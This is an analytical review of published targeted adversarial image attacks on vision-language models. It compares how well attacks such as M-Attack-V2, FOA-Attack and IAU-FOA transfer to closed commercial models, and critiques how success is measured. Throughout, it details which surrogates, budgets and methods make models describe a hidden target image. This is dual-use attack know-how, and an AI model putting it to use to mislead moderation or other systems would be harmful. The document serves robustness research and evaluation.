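When both attacks used MPCAttack's surrogates, M-Attack-V2 outperformed MPCAttack by 26, 24 and 32 points. The average gap was 27 points, compared with 11 from adding the two non-CLIP models to PE+. On these victims, the method seems to matter more than the surrogates. But M-Attack-V2 also uses ten crops per round, auxiliary target images and a different update rule, so its advantage can't be attributed to the matching loss alone. The comparison also comes from the team that developed M-Attack-V2.

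The step from M-Attack to M-Attack-V2 can be divided in a similar way, using the ablation of crops and auxiliary targets:

| Version | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 24% | 40% |
| PE+ and the new update rule, one crop, no auxiliary targets | 32% | 49% |
| Full M-Attack-V2 | 58% | 68% |

The new encoders and update rule together account for eight or nine points of the gain, and multiple crops with auxiliary targets account for the rest. This split is rough, because M-Attack scored 40% on Astra in one test and 35% in another at the same step size. The total gain is much more certain, because the full method led M-Attack by 25 to 29 points on the three OpenAI models when tested on 1,000 pairs.

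The results differ for the older victims. On Claude 3.7, changing the pair of encoders changed the result by up to 65 points, more than any change of loss did in the published ablations. A surrogate set without an encoder that uses 32-pixel patches probably lacked something this victim depended on, which no matching rule could supply. M-Attack and most of its successors include such an encoder, so this choice explains less of the remaining differences between them.

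Success rates from different papers may reflect different surrogates as well as different methods. FOA-Attack used three CLIP encoders and IAU-FOA uses five models, so the difference between their published rates does not isolate the effect of unbalanced transport or recoloured copies. IAU-FOA's surrogates also include InternVL3-1B, and its victims include the 14-billion and 78-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3. Success on those two victims may depend on features shared across the family, which makes them a weaker test of transfer than the closed models.

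## How success is measured, and how far reported rates can be compared

Published success rates also differ because papers count success differently. At a budget of 16, M-Attack's reported success rates against GPT-4o are 95%, 87%, 60% and 47%, depending on the number of images, the judge and the score that counts as a success. Two papers report sharply different results for how badly whole-image matching fails, which affects how much the local methods appear to improve on it.

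### From two descriptions to a success rate

Most later papers follow the procedure of Li and colleagues, which has four steps:

1. The victim model describes the perturbed image. Jia and colleagues give every model the same prompt, "Describe this image."
2. The same victim model describes the target image.
3. A language model acting as judge reads the two descriptions and rates their similarity from 0 to 1.
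4. The attack counts as a success if the rating passes a threshold.

The judge is given only the two texts, not the images. An attack therefore succeeds if the victim model describes the perturbed image much as it describes the target, even if its description of the target is wrong.

The judge's prompt explains what the ratings mean, roughly as follows:

| Rating | Relation between the two descriptions |
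|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Unrelated |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Same general theme, but not the same description |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Same subject, with details missing or a different perspective |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Same subject and core meaning |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Same subject, closely related descriptions |
| 1.0 | Almost the same meaning |

A shared theme is enough to meet Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.3. If the target shows a child eating cake, the description "a family gathered around a dinner table" could pass. Jia and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 requires the same subject, which is closer to what most readers would expect of a targeted attack.

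Both papers state that the rating must exceed the threshold, but judging by their results, a rating equal to it also seems to count. In Li and colleagues' test on 1,000 images, every attack and model has the same success rate at 0.4 as at 0.5, and the same rate at 0.6 as at 0.7. The judge evidently uses only a few values, most likely the bottom edges of the bands (0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9). Jia and colleagues report an average rating of 0.50 for M-Attack on GPT-4o. The average would be between 0.49 and 0.51 if ratings fell on the bottom edges and equal ratings counted, but at least 0.57 if ratings came in steps of 0.1 and had to exceed each threshold.

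About a quarter of M-Attack's images on GPT-4o seem to have a rating of exactly 0.3. If success required more than 0.3, as the paper states, M-Attack's success rate on the 1,000 images would be 61% instead of 87%.

### What the threshold does to a comparison

Jia and colleagues scored the same 1,000 images at several thresholds. These are the success rates on GPT-4o:

| Threshold | AnyAttack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack |
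|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40.8% | 86.8% | 94.8% | 8.0 points |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 60.3% | 75.1% | 14.8 points |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 38.8% | 57.9% | 19.1 points |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 23.6% | 37.2% | 13.6 points |
| 0.9 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 11.2% | 6.5 points |

FOA-Attack's lead is largest at middle thresholds, because both attacks' success rates are close to 100% at the lowest threshold and close to zero at the highest. A paper could report a lead of 8 or 19 points from the same descriptions, depending on the threshold it chose.

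Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 removes four fifths of AnyAttack's successes, so the attack mostly gets the victim model to describe something on the target's theme. The ranking of attacks on Claude 3.5 also depends on the threshold. Li and colleagues found AnyAttack ahead of M-Attack at 0.3 (21.1% to 19.4%) but behind it at 0.5 (4.6% to 5.5%), though neither gap is large enough to rule out chance.

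### Counting keywords instead

The keyword matching rate (KMR) uses hand-written keywords as its standard, so the standard stays the same even if the victim model misdescribes the target image. With three keywords per image, the loosest level requires one match, the middle level two and the strictest all three.

A language model still does the matching, and it accepts near-synonyms such as "chew" for "bite". Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of its output by hand but don't report how often they agreed with it. They don't describe any manual review of the similarity ratings. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* calls KMR a "judgment-free" check, but KMR still depends on the language model's judgment of what counts as a match.

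KMR is more useful than success rate for claims about detail, because success depends on a similarity rating for which the judge is instructed to ignore fine details. On GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded on 95 of 100 images at a threshold of 0.3, but the victim's description matched every keyword for only 13. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports that M-Attack-V2 raised the share of images with every keyword matched from 10% to 20% on GPT-6 Astra. For most images, these attacks transfer the subject or part of it rather than the whole scene.

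### Matches that the attack didn't cause

Two unrelated photographs can share a theme or a keyword, so some clean images would pass these tests. Scoring the clean photographs against the same targets would show how often this happens. Zhao and colleagues included clean images in their 2023 results, but the main comparison tables in the M-Attack, M-Attack-V2, FOA-Attack and FRA-Attack papers omit them.

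An attack that almost never works gives a rough estimate of how often descriptions match keywords by chance. In *Pushing the Frontier*, AttackVLM succeeded on 0% to 3% of images at a threshold of 0.3 against three current models, yet 13% to 17% of the descriptions matched at least one keyword. This suggests that the loosest keyword measure has a background rate of about one in seven on current models. The rate was 4% to 9% in Li and colleagues' test on older models, perhaps because older models write shorter descriptions, which give a word like "man" or "tree" fewer chances to match.

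The background rate for the similarity rating is low on most victims but very high on one. On Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the FRA-Attack paper reports success rates of 54% to 68% at a threshold of 0.3 for three weak attacks whose rates never exceeded 11% on the other five open models. The judge probably finds a common theme in Gemma's descriptions of unrelated pictures. Gemma isn't unusually easy to fool, because M-Attack's success rate at 0.5 was lower on Gemma than on any of the other five.

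A simple correction is possible. If an attack really works on a share s of the images, and the judge passes a share f of the rest by mistake, then:

observed rate = s + (1 − s) · f,  so  s = (observed rate − f) / (1 − f).

On GPT-5.4, M-Attack's observed rate at a threshold of 0.3 was 55.4%. Using AttackVLM's 4% as an estimate of f, the corrected rate is 53.5%. On Gemma at 0.5, M-Attack's observed rate was 18.9% against a background of about 14%, so the corrected rate is only 6%. False positives are therefore a minor problem for most of the closed models, but they make the Gemma results nearly useless at low thresholds.

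Shuffling the targets would give a better estimate of f. The judge would compare each perturbed image's description with the description of another image's target, so any success would be a false positive. This would require no new images or further queries to the victim model.

### Descriptions of both pictures, and other questions

The judge has no information about the source image, so it can't check whether the victim still recognises that image. Under its prompt, extra information should also not lower the rating much if it doesn't contradict the other description. "A harbour at sunset, with a birthday cake in the foreground" could therefore score well when the target is a cake, even though the victim also described the original harbour correctly. KMR has the same limitation because it counts only target keywords.

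This difference is important for some purposes. An attacker who wants a moderation system to remove a harmless photograph may need only one alarming phrase in the description, while one who wants to hide the original content needs the description to omit the harbour. Scoring each description against both pictures would show whether it matches only the target, only the source, both, or neither.

These tests also cover a narrower range of prompts than ordinary use. "Describe this image" leaves open what the victim model mentions, while a user might ask how many boats are in the harbour. A specific question could direct the model to parts of the source image that survived the attack, or lead it to report something that isn't there. The FRA-Attack paper lists this among its limitations and leaves visual questions and longer conversations to future work. A 60% success rate on descriptions therefore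 doesn't imply a 60% chance of misleading a model on every task.

### How much the budget matters

Success falls steeply as the perturbation budget shrinks. In the table below, the first three results columns show Li and colleagues' success rates for M-Attack at a threshold of 0.3. The last column shows FRA-Attack's average success rate over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at a threshold of 0.5.

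| Budget (ε) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% | 28.3% |
| 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% | 60.0% |
| 32 | – | – | – | 80.0% |

Halving the budget from 16 to 8 lowered M-Attack's success rate by 13 points on GPT-4o and 32 on Gemini. GPT-4o was so easy to fool at 16 that the rate had little room to rise, so the 13-point difference hides much of the larger budget's benefit. On the newer models, FRA-Attack's success rate falls by more than half at 8. *Pushing the Frontier* reports that every transfer attack it tested remained weak on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at a budget of 4.

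### Whether people can see the change

These papers usually describe their perturbations as imperceptible, and the headline rates assume that this is true at a budget of 16. Li and colleagues support the description with the average size of the perturbation, which is about 8 levels for M-Attack. But average size doesn't determine whether a perturbation is visible. A faint tint, fine grain and the faint outline of a cake could all have the same average size, and a viewer might notice only one of them.

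A rough calculation suggests that the full budget can be visible. In a mid-grey area (value 128), the attack can push neighbouring pixels to 112 and 144. On an ordinary screen, the difference between the light from these two pixels is about 27% of their combined light. People can detect regular patterns at around 1% contrast, measured the same way, in good viewing conditions. Fine grain is harder to see than a regular pattern, especially in foliage or on a small display, and a 224-pixel picture is small on most screens. But a viewer who enlarged a photograph with a clear sky would probably notice the grain.

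The teams' own visual comparisons don't settle this. Li and colleagues judge their images subtler than those of SSA-CWA and AnyAttack. Jia and colleagues find more noticeable noise in M-Attack's images than in FOA-Attack's. But *Pushing the Frontier* measures almost the same perturbation size for M-Attack and FOA-Attack, so any visible difference between them must come from the perturbation's pattern.

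*Pushing the Frontier* also reports a small human study, which found M-Attack-V2's images visually comparable to M-Attack's and better than those of the other attacks. The study ranks the attacks against each other, but it doesn't show whether people would notice that the images had been altered. A stronger test would show people clean and perturbed photographs one at a time and ask whether each had been altered. The paper's main examples of perturbed images use a budget of 8, half that of the main experiments.

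The FRA-Attack paper describes a budget of 32 as far beyond what researchers conventionally treat as imperceptible. A budget of 16 is therefore a convention that allows comparison between attacks, rather than an established limit of human vision.

### A baseline that scores 2% or 70%

Reported rates conflict most seriously for AttackVLM, the standard example of whole-image matching. The table compares success rates on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3. The first column is from Li and colleagues, who used 1,000 images for AnyAttack and M-Attack and 100 for the other attacks. The second is from Jia and colleagues, who used 1,000 for every attack. The AdvDiffVLM attack uses an image-generating diffusion model.

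| Attack | M-Attack paper | FOA-Attack paper |
|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, ViT-B/16 | 2% | 40.8% |
| AttackVLM, ViT-B/32 | 2% | 20.1% |
| AttackVLM, LAION-trained ViT-g/14 | 2% | 69.9% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 2% | 3.2% |
| SSA-CWA | 9% | 3.8% |
| AnyAttack | 41.9% | 40.8% |
| M-Attack | 86.8% | 86.8% |

The difference between 2% and 69.9% probably comes from how one of the teams ran AttackVLM. It is too large to be chance. A different version of GPT-4o, a more lenient judge or easier target images can't explain it either, because any of these should have raised the other attacks' rates too.

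Jia and colleagues' rates for AnyAttack match Li and colleagues' to the last digit at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on all three models that both papers tested. Jia and colleagues may have reused the published figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The two papers' rates for M-Attack differ slightly at the higher thresholds, so Jia and colleagues seem more likely to have measured those again.

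Other results support the low figure. Li and colleagues tried five step sizes for AttackVLM, and its success rate on GPT-4o stayed between 0% and 3%. The SGHA-Attack team used a different judge and found a rate of 0% on GPT-4o. The FRA-Attack paper reports at most 1% at a threshold of 0.5 on six newer closed models. It also reports 1% on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, whereas even the weakest of Jia and colleagues' three versions reached 9.7% on the earlier Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These teams may have shared code, though, so a mistake could have spread from one paper to the next.

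The FOA-Attack paper is also inconsistent about this baseline. In its text, the competing attacks score below 8% on Gemini 2.0, but its table gives 28.9% for AttackVLM with the LAION encoder. The paper also reports that 39.7% of GPT-4o's descriptions of that version's images had the same subject as the target, but only 7% matched any of the target's keywords. These figures can hardly both be true of the same images, since a description of the same subject should usually match at least one keyword.

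The keyword results for competing attacks probably come from the earlier paper, since all 21 KMR values that Jia and colleagues give for those attacks on GPT-4o are identical to those of Li and colleagues. This explains the contradiction, but it also makes FOA-Attack and M-Attack harder to compare. FOA-Attack's descriptions matched every keyword for 27% of images, compared with 13% for M-Attack, but these figures seem to come from separate experiments, which may have used different targets. Jia and colleagues took theirs from COCO, while *Pushing the Frontier* says that M-Attack's came from the same competition dataset as the source images.

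The AttackVLM rates may be high because Jia and colleagues ran the attack inside M-Attack's code and left the random crops on. Li and colleagues' ablation implies that M-Attack with a single encoder would reach about 55% on GPT-4o, within the 20% to 70% range of the three AttackVLM versions. This explanation is a guess, but anyone with both sets of code could check it.

M-Attack did better than whole-image matching on GPT-4o whichever figure is right, but how much cropping helped depends on the figure. If the low figure is right, cropping turned an attack that nearly always failed into one that usually worked. If the high figure is right, whole-image matching with one well-chosen encoder already succeeded on 39.7% of images at a threshold of 0.5, and M-Attack raised that to 60.3% with the help of two more encoders. The claim that whole-image matching fails on GPT-4o would then be wrong, and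 cropping would help far less than the jump from 5% to 95% in Li and colleagues' ablation suggests. The low figure has more support, from three teams and many victim models.

### A hundred images or a thousand

If an attack succeeds on a share p of n images, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50%, this is 5 percentage points for 100 images and 1.6 for 1,000. If two attacks are tested on separate sets of 100 images, their success rates would need to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. A smaller difference can be significant if both attacks are tested on the same images.

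Both papers that introduced the main attacks ran tests at each size:

| Attack and victim | Threshold | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | 0.3 | 95% | 86.8% |
| M-Attack, Gemini 2.0 | 0.3 | 78% | 76.3% |
| M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | 0.3 | 29% | 19.4% |
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | 0.5 | 73% | 60.3% |
| M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 6.0% |
| FOA-Attack, GPT-4o | 0.5 | 81% | 75.1% |
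| FOA-Attack, Claude 3.5 | 0.5 | 16% | 11.9% |

The smaller test gave the higher rate every time. For 95 successes out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 89% to 98%, so the result on 1,000 images is just outside it. Li and colleagues claim a success rate of over 90% in their paper's title, but for GPT-4o this holds only on the smaller set.

If both papers used the same 100 images and those images were easy, that could explain this whole pattern. Tuning on the small set could also contribute. Li and colleagues chose a smaller step size for Claude 3.5 because it worked better, and the rate on 100 images rose from 26% to 29%.

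These standard errors cover only the variation from the choice of images, but the random crops, the victim's sampling and the judge also add variation. *Pushing the Frontier* used a single random seed for all its experiments, so we can't tell from its rates how much a new set of crops would change them. It also warns that companies update their models, so it may be impossible to repeat a test on exactly the same victim.

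### When other teams rerun the attacks

The best evidence about how the main attacks compare comes from teams that didn't design them. The FRA-Attack paper tested M-Attack, FOA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on the same 1,000 image pairs and 15 victim models. M-Attack-V2 did best on all 15, followed by FOA-Attack and then M-Attack. The team wanted its own attack to win but had no obvious stake in the order of the other three, so the ranking is fairly convincing.

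The size of the gaps is less stable. Jia and colleagues found that FOA-Attack beat M-Attack by an average of 10.5 points on five closed models. In the FRA-Attack paper, the average lead on six newer closed models is 4.8 points. The M-Attack-V2 team found leads of 4, 5 and 2 points on three models, though with only 100 images and a threshold of 0.3. The tested models differ, and FOA-Attack's second attempts may account for some of its larger lead in the original paper. Still, both tests by other teams suggest a real but modest advantage.

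The same attack name can also refer to different versions. The FRA-Attack team ran M-Attack-V2 without its auxiliary target images and with three surrogate encoders instead of the four in PE+. They argue that the auxiliary images bring in outside data and replace a single target with a group of similar pictures. Removing them is a reasonable way to give all the attacks the same task, but FRA-Attack's average lead of 6.4 points across the 15 victims is over a reduced version of M-Attack-V2.

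Papers also use different judges. The FRA-Attack paper uses GPT-4o, while *Pushing the Frontier* uses GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of its victim models. A stricter judge lowers every rate, so a lower rate in a later paper doesn't prove that the newer victims are more robust.

These papers share a source dataset, a perturbation budget and a judge prompt, which makes their results look more comparable than they are. The FRA-Attack team's fixed set of 1,000 pairs comes closest to a common benchmark. If researchers also published the perturbed images and the victim models' descriptions, others could apply one judge and one threshold to all the attacks. They could also settle the AttackVLM dispute by giving both teams' images to the same victim model.

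## What closed-source models did with these images

In early 2025, these attacks fooled OpenAI's models most easily and Anthropic's least easily, but by October 2026 the order had reversed. M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o and 29% against Claude 3.5, measured on 100 image pairs at a threshold of 0.3. Against newer models, it succeeded on 40% of images for GPT-6 Astra and 85% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

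The reversal appears in three teams' results, so it probably isn't an accident of one experiment. Researchers can still only guess at its cause, because the companies rarely disclose how their models process images.

### The models of 2025

The early results are now mostly of historical interest. Li and colleagues reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, and 78% on Gemini 2.0, again at a threshold of 0.3 with 100 pairs. FOA-Attack was tested at a stricter threshold of 0.5 on 1,000 pairs. Its success rates followed the same order by company, with 75.1% on GPT-4o, 53.4% on Gemini 2.0 and 11.9% on Claude 3.5.

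This order held for the next generation of models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* tested M-Attack-V2 on 100 image pairs, with a similarity threshold of 0.3 for success. In its tests on older models, the attack succeeded on nearly every image against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but on only about two thirds against Claude 3.7.

### How the order reversed

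M-Attack is the best attack for tracking the change, because later teams kept using it as a baseline. These are its success rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 1,000 image pairs per model:

| Company | FOA-Attack tests, 2025 | FRA-Attack tests, 2026 | IAU-FOA tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 60.3%, GPT-4.1 60.8% | GPT-5.2 24.0%, GPT-5.4 23.4% | GPT-5.4 21.9%, GPT-5.5 28.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 44.8% | Gemini 2.5 Flash 42.9%, Gemini 3 Flash 26.8% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 31.2%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 30.9% |
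| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 6.0%, Claude 3.7 8.9% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 42.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 49.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 42.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 53.5% |

M-Attack's success rate fell by more than half on OpenAI's models but rose from under 10% to between 42% and 54% on Anthropic's. The two 2026 papers each tested both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their results differ by at most two percentage points.

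Differences in how the teams ran the attack don't seem large enough to explain the reversal. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* used the same three CLIP encoders as the original M-Attack, but apparently added momentum. In an earlier test on Claude 3.7, adding momentum gave a gain of 11 points, about a third of the smallest rise in the table. Jia and colleagues limited every description to 25 words in the IAU-FOA paper, so longer answers from one company's models probably don't explain the order in their tests. A change of judge can't easily explain the reversal either, since each paper used one judge for all its victim models.

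The reversal seems to combine two separate changes. Anthropic's models became easier to fool between Claude 3.7 and the 4.6 models, while OpenAI's became harder to fool after GPT-5. At a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack succeeded 93% to 98% of the time on GPT-5 and 55.4% of the time on GPT-5.4.

### Results from August and October 2026

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five newer models at a threshold of 0.5, with 1,000 pairs per model. All three attacks used the same five surrogates.

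| Victim model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |

OpenAI's models were the hardest to fool with every attack. M-Attack-V2 fooled Claude Opus 5 more often than Gemini 3.7 Flash, while MPCAttack and IAU-FOA fooled Gemini more often. M-Attack-V2's success rate on Claude was 2.3 times its average on the GPT-5.6 models, while IAU-FOA's was only 1.3 times its average on them. One attack's success rate on a model therefore isn't a general measure of that model's robustness.

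IAU-FOA's earlier tests on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 suggest that OpenAI's models were still becoming harder to fool, since all the GPT-5.6 rates are lower. On the same 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 had reached 38.3% on GPT-5.4 and 45.4% on GPT-5.5, and IAU-FOA had reached 67.2% and 69.6%.

The October 2026 revision of *Pushing the Frontier* covers the newest models, but it uses the looser threshold of 0.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge. Its main results use 100 pairs, and a second test uses 1,000 pairs for every victim model except Claude.

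| Victim model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – |

The paper's abstract gives the results on 100 pairs. In the larger test, M-Attack-V2's rate is 1 to 15 points lower on all five models covered, although its lead over M-Attack grows on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 would probably also fall somewhat with more pairs. But the gap between Claude and the OpenAI models is much larger than these drops, and the tests of Claude Opus 5 on 1,000 pairs show a gap in the same direction.

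The larger test also includes FOA-Attack, which did four to eight points better than M-Attack on four of the five models but eight points worse on GPT-6 Luna (24% against 32%). With 1,000 pairs, differences of eight points are too large to put down to chance. FOA-Attack's additions to M-Attack therefore seem to help against most victim models but not all.

At a budget of 16, rates close to 100% hide differences between the easier victims. Smaller budgets bring them out. These are M-Attack-V2's rates at 0.3 with 100 pairs:

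| Budget | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 57% |
| 8 | 44% | 51% | 49% | 69% | 98% |
| 16 | 68% | 64% | 58% | 94% | 100% |

Grok 4.7 is by far the easiest of these models to fool. A budget of 4 works about as well on it as a budget of 16 does on GPT-6 Luna. Gemini 3.8 Flash is no easier to fool than the OpenAI models at a budget of 4, but the attack's success rate on it rises much faster as the budget grows.

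### Reasoning models

Reasoning made almost no difference in these tests, although writing out intermediate steps before answering might help a model detect that something in the picture doesn't fit.

M-Attack succeeded on over 90% of images against o1, much as it did against GPT-4o. M-Attack-V2 reached 98% on o3, at 0.3 with 100 pairs. *Pushing the Frontier* also varied how much reasoning GPT-5 did:

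| Attack | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| FOA-Attack | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

With 100 pairs, these small differences could easily be noise, and rates this high leave little room to detect an effect. However, the share of descriptions with at least one target keyword fell for all three attacks between low and high reasoning effort, by nine, three and four points. More reasoning may have helped GPT-5 a little, but not enough to be a useful defence.

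FRA-Attack provides a better test of the effect of thinking mode, because its success rates were further from 100%. It tries four attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with and without thinking, at a threshold of 0.5. Across the 12 comparisons, thinking changed the success rate by between −3.6 and +3.8 points, and the average change was zero.

Both papers attribute this to the models processing the image before they reason about it. The FRA-Attack paper suggests that the attack corrupts the model's perception, so further reasoning relies only on bad evidence. *Pushing the Frontier* similarly argues that reasoning in text doesn't directly change the image encoder's features.

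This explanation fits the results but is incomplete for o3, which can also zoom in on part of a picture. In one example, o3 flagged the central area as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but its final answer still resembled the target. Zooming in presumably gives the encoder an enlarged crop, and M-Attack-V2 optimises the perturbation so that enlarged crops resemble the target. Zooming in may therefore show the model more of the same false content. The attack uses only crops that cover at least half of the picture, so a much tighter zoom might work better, but the published tests don't measure this.

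A model can also detect signs of tampering and still misidentify the image. o3 mentioned suspicious artifacts in some pictures but still described the target. Motkuri and Kanyid's student poster, *Region-Based Adversarial Image Generation for Vision–Language Models*, compares FOA-Attack with M-Attack on Qwen, GPT-4o and GPT-5. It shows an altered photograph of a panda that a model described as a "slightly grainy" picture of a dog. The prompt in such tests asks only for a description. A model might treat the grain as evidence of tampering if asked whether someone had altered the picture.

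### Why some models are harder to fool

The FRA-Attack paper notes that the commercial models' visual architectures aren't public. Outside researchers can therefore test explanations directly only on open models, and have to infer what happens inside the commercial ones from patterns in the success rates.

Models from the same company and generation had similar rates. M-Attack-V2's rates on the three GPT-5.6 models, which cover several levels of capability and cost, were within eight points of each other. In the FRA-Attack tests, the rates on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed by less than two points. The gaps between companies were often 20 points or more. This suggests that the similarity comes from something a company's models share within a generation, such as an image encoder, a preprocessing step or training data.

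The size of the language model seems less important. In the IAU-FOA paper, Jia and colleagues tested the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL on 1,000 pairs, at a threshold of 0.5. M-Attack succeeded on 56.9% of images against the smaller version and 57.1% against the larger. The rates for M-Attack-V2 and IAU-FOA also stayed within about a point between the two sizes. In the FRA-Attack tests on the newer Qwen3-VL, M-Attack's rate was seven points lower on the 32-billion-parameter version than on the 8-billion one, which is still a small gap compared with the differences between companies.

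The FRA-Attack paper also tested six open models with CLIP-style, SigLIP or AIMv2 encoders. M-Attack-V2's success rate on them ranged from 30.2% to 77.9%, even though all its surrogates were CLIP models. Perturbations computed on CLIP can therefore transfer to models with other kinds of encoder. But the six models also differ in size, input resolution and training, so the test can't show how much of the variation comes from the encoder.

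For Anthropic's models, there is better evidence that something in the visual system changed. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were nearly immune to perturbations made only on encoders with 16-pixel patches, and attacks on them depended on encoders with 32-pixel patches. In a test with 100 pairs and a threshold of 0.5, the FRA-Attack team used a single 16-pixel encoder, ViT-B/16, as the surrogate:

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
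|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| FOA-Attack | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 7% | 13% | 7% |
| FRA-Attack | 6% | 23% | 14% |

All the rates are low, but the three stronger attacks did best on Claude, and FRA-Attack's lead there is too large to be due to chance. Claude's earlier resistance to this type of surrogate seems to have weakened. Anthropic may have adopted an encoder with smaller patches or changed how it resizes images, and these results fit either explanation.

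The test images are 224 pixels wide, and a commercial system may enlarge them before encoding. Enlarging blurs the boundaries between neighbouring pixels and changes how much of the perturbation falls into each patch, so two companies with the same encoder could get different results. Some systems also cut large images into tiles and encode each one, but tiling is less likely to explain these test results because a 224-pixel image would often fit into one tile. Researchers could check the effect of resizing by changing only that step on an open model.

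A comparison with AnyAttack hints that OpenAI's models resist some kinds of perturbation more than others. These are the rates at 0.3 on 1,000 pairs:

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 22% | 23% | 29% | 27% |
| M-Attack | 28% | 26% | 32% | 72% |

AnyAttack does about as well on the OpenAI models as on Gemini, while M-Attack does less than half as well on the OpenAI models as on Gemini. If OpenAI's systems simply filtered out altered pictures, AnyAttack should have done worse on them too. The OpenAI models may be less sensitive than Gemini to M-Attack's particular patterns. Alternatively, AnyAttack's perturbations may survive resizing or smoothing better because they change colour values by nearly twice as much on average. The two attacks differ in too many ways for us to tell which explanation is right.

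Removing IAU-FOA's recoloured copies also had different effects by company, lowering the success rate by 20 and 31 points on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and by 13 and 26 points on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by only 8 and 10 points on the two Gemini models. The full attack succeeded on 81% to 92% of images against all six models, so the smaller drops on Gemini don't come from a lower starting point. Companies may normalise brightness and colour differently. Or the copies may mainly reduce overfitting to the surrogates, and the surrogates may resemble Gemini's encoder more closely.

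A company could make its model harder to fool by training it on adversarial images, or by accident through a change to its general training. The published success rates don't distinguish these cases from a change of encoder. A separate filter that blocks suspicious pictures would be easier to detect, because it would produce refusals. Li and colleagues mention that Google's Bard rejected 5% of the images in the 2023 tests of SSA-CWA. In the success rates for newer models, refusals and correct descriptions of the source image both count as failures. Publishing the two separately would show whether filters contribute to OpenAI's lower rates.

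### What a wrong caption means for real use

All the 2026 success rates above come from requests to describe a picture, but most practical harms depend on what a system then does with it. For example, a shopping assistant might need to read a price, and a moderation system has to apply a policy.

The nearest evidence on other tasks is older and weaker. The attack by Hu and colleagues made LLaVA worse at answering questions about pictures, but it was untargeted and LLaVA is an open model. In AnyAttack's test, commercial models judged whether a text fitted a picture. This is closer to a moderation decision, but the question contained the attacker's text. Neither result gives a reliable estimate for current commercial models.

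The harm a false description could do also depends on how much of the target it contains. On 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 got every target keyword into the description for 17% or 18% of images on the OpenAI models, 39% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% on Grok 4.7. On OpenAI's models, it is therefore much easier to produce a false description that only has to match the target's theme than one that must include several of its details. People wrote the keywords for 100 of the targets, and GPT-6 Astra wrote the rest. For targets that had keywords from both, the two sets led to the same decision on this measure 93% of the time.

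*Pushing the Frontier* found that M-Attack-V2 also works when the source image is a chest X-ray or an overhead photograph rather than an everyday photograph. At the 0.3 threshold, the attack succeeded on 97% of the X-rays against GPT-4o, 83% against Claude 3.7 and 95% against Gemini 2.5. For the overhead photographs, the rates were 93%, 73% and 97%.

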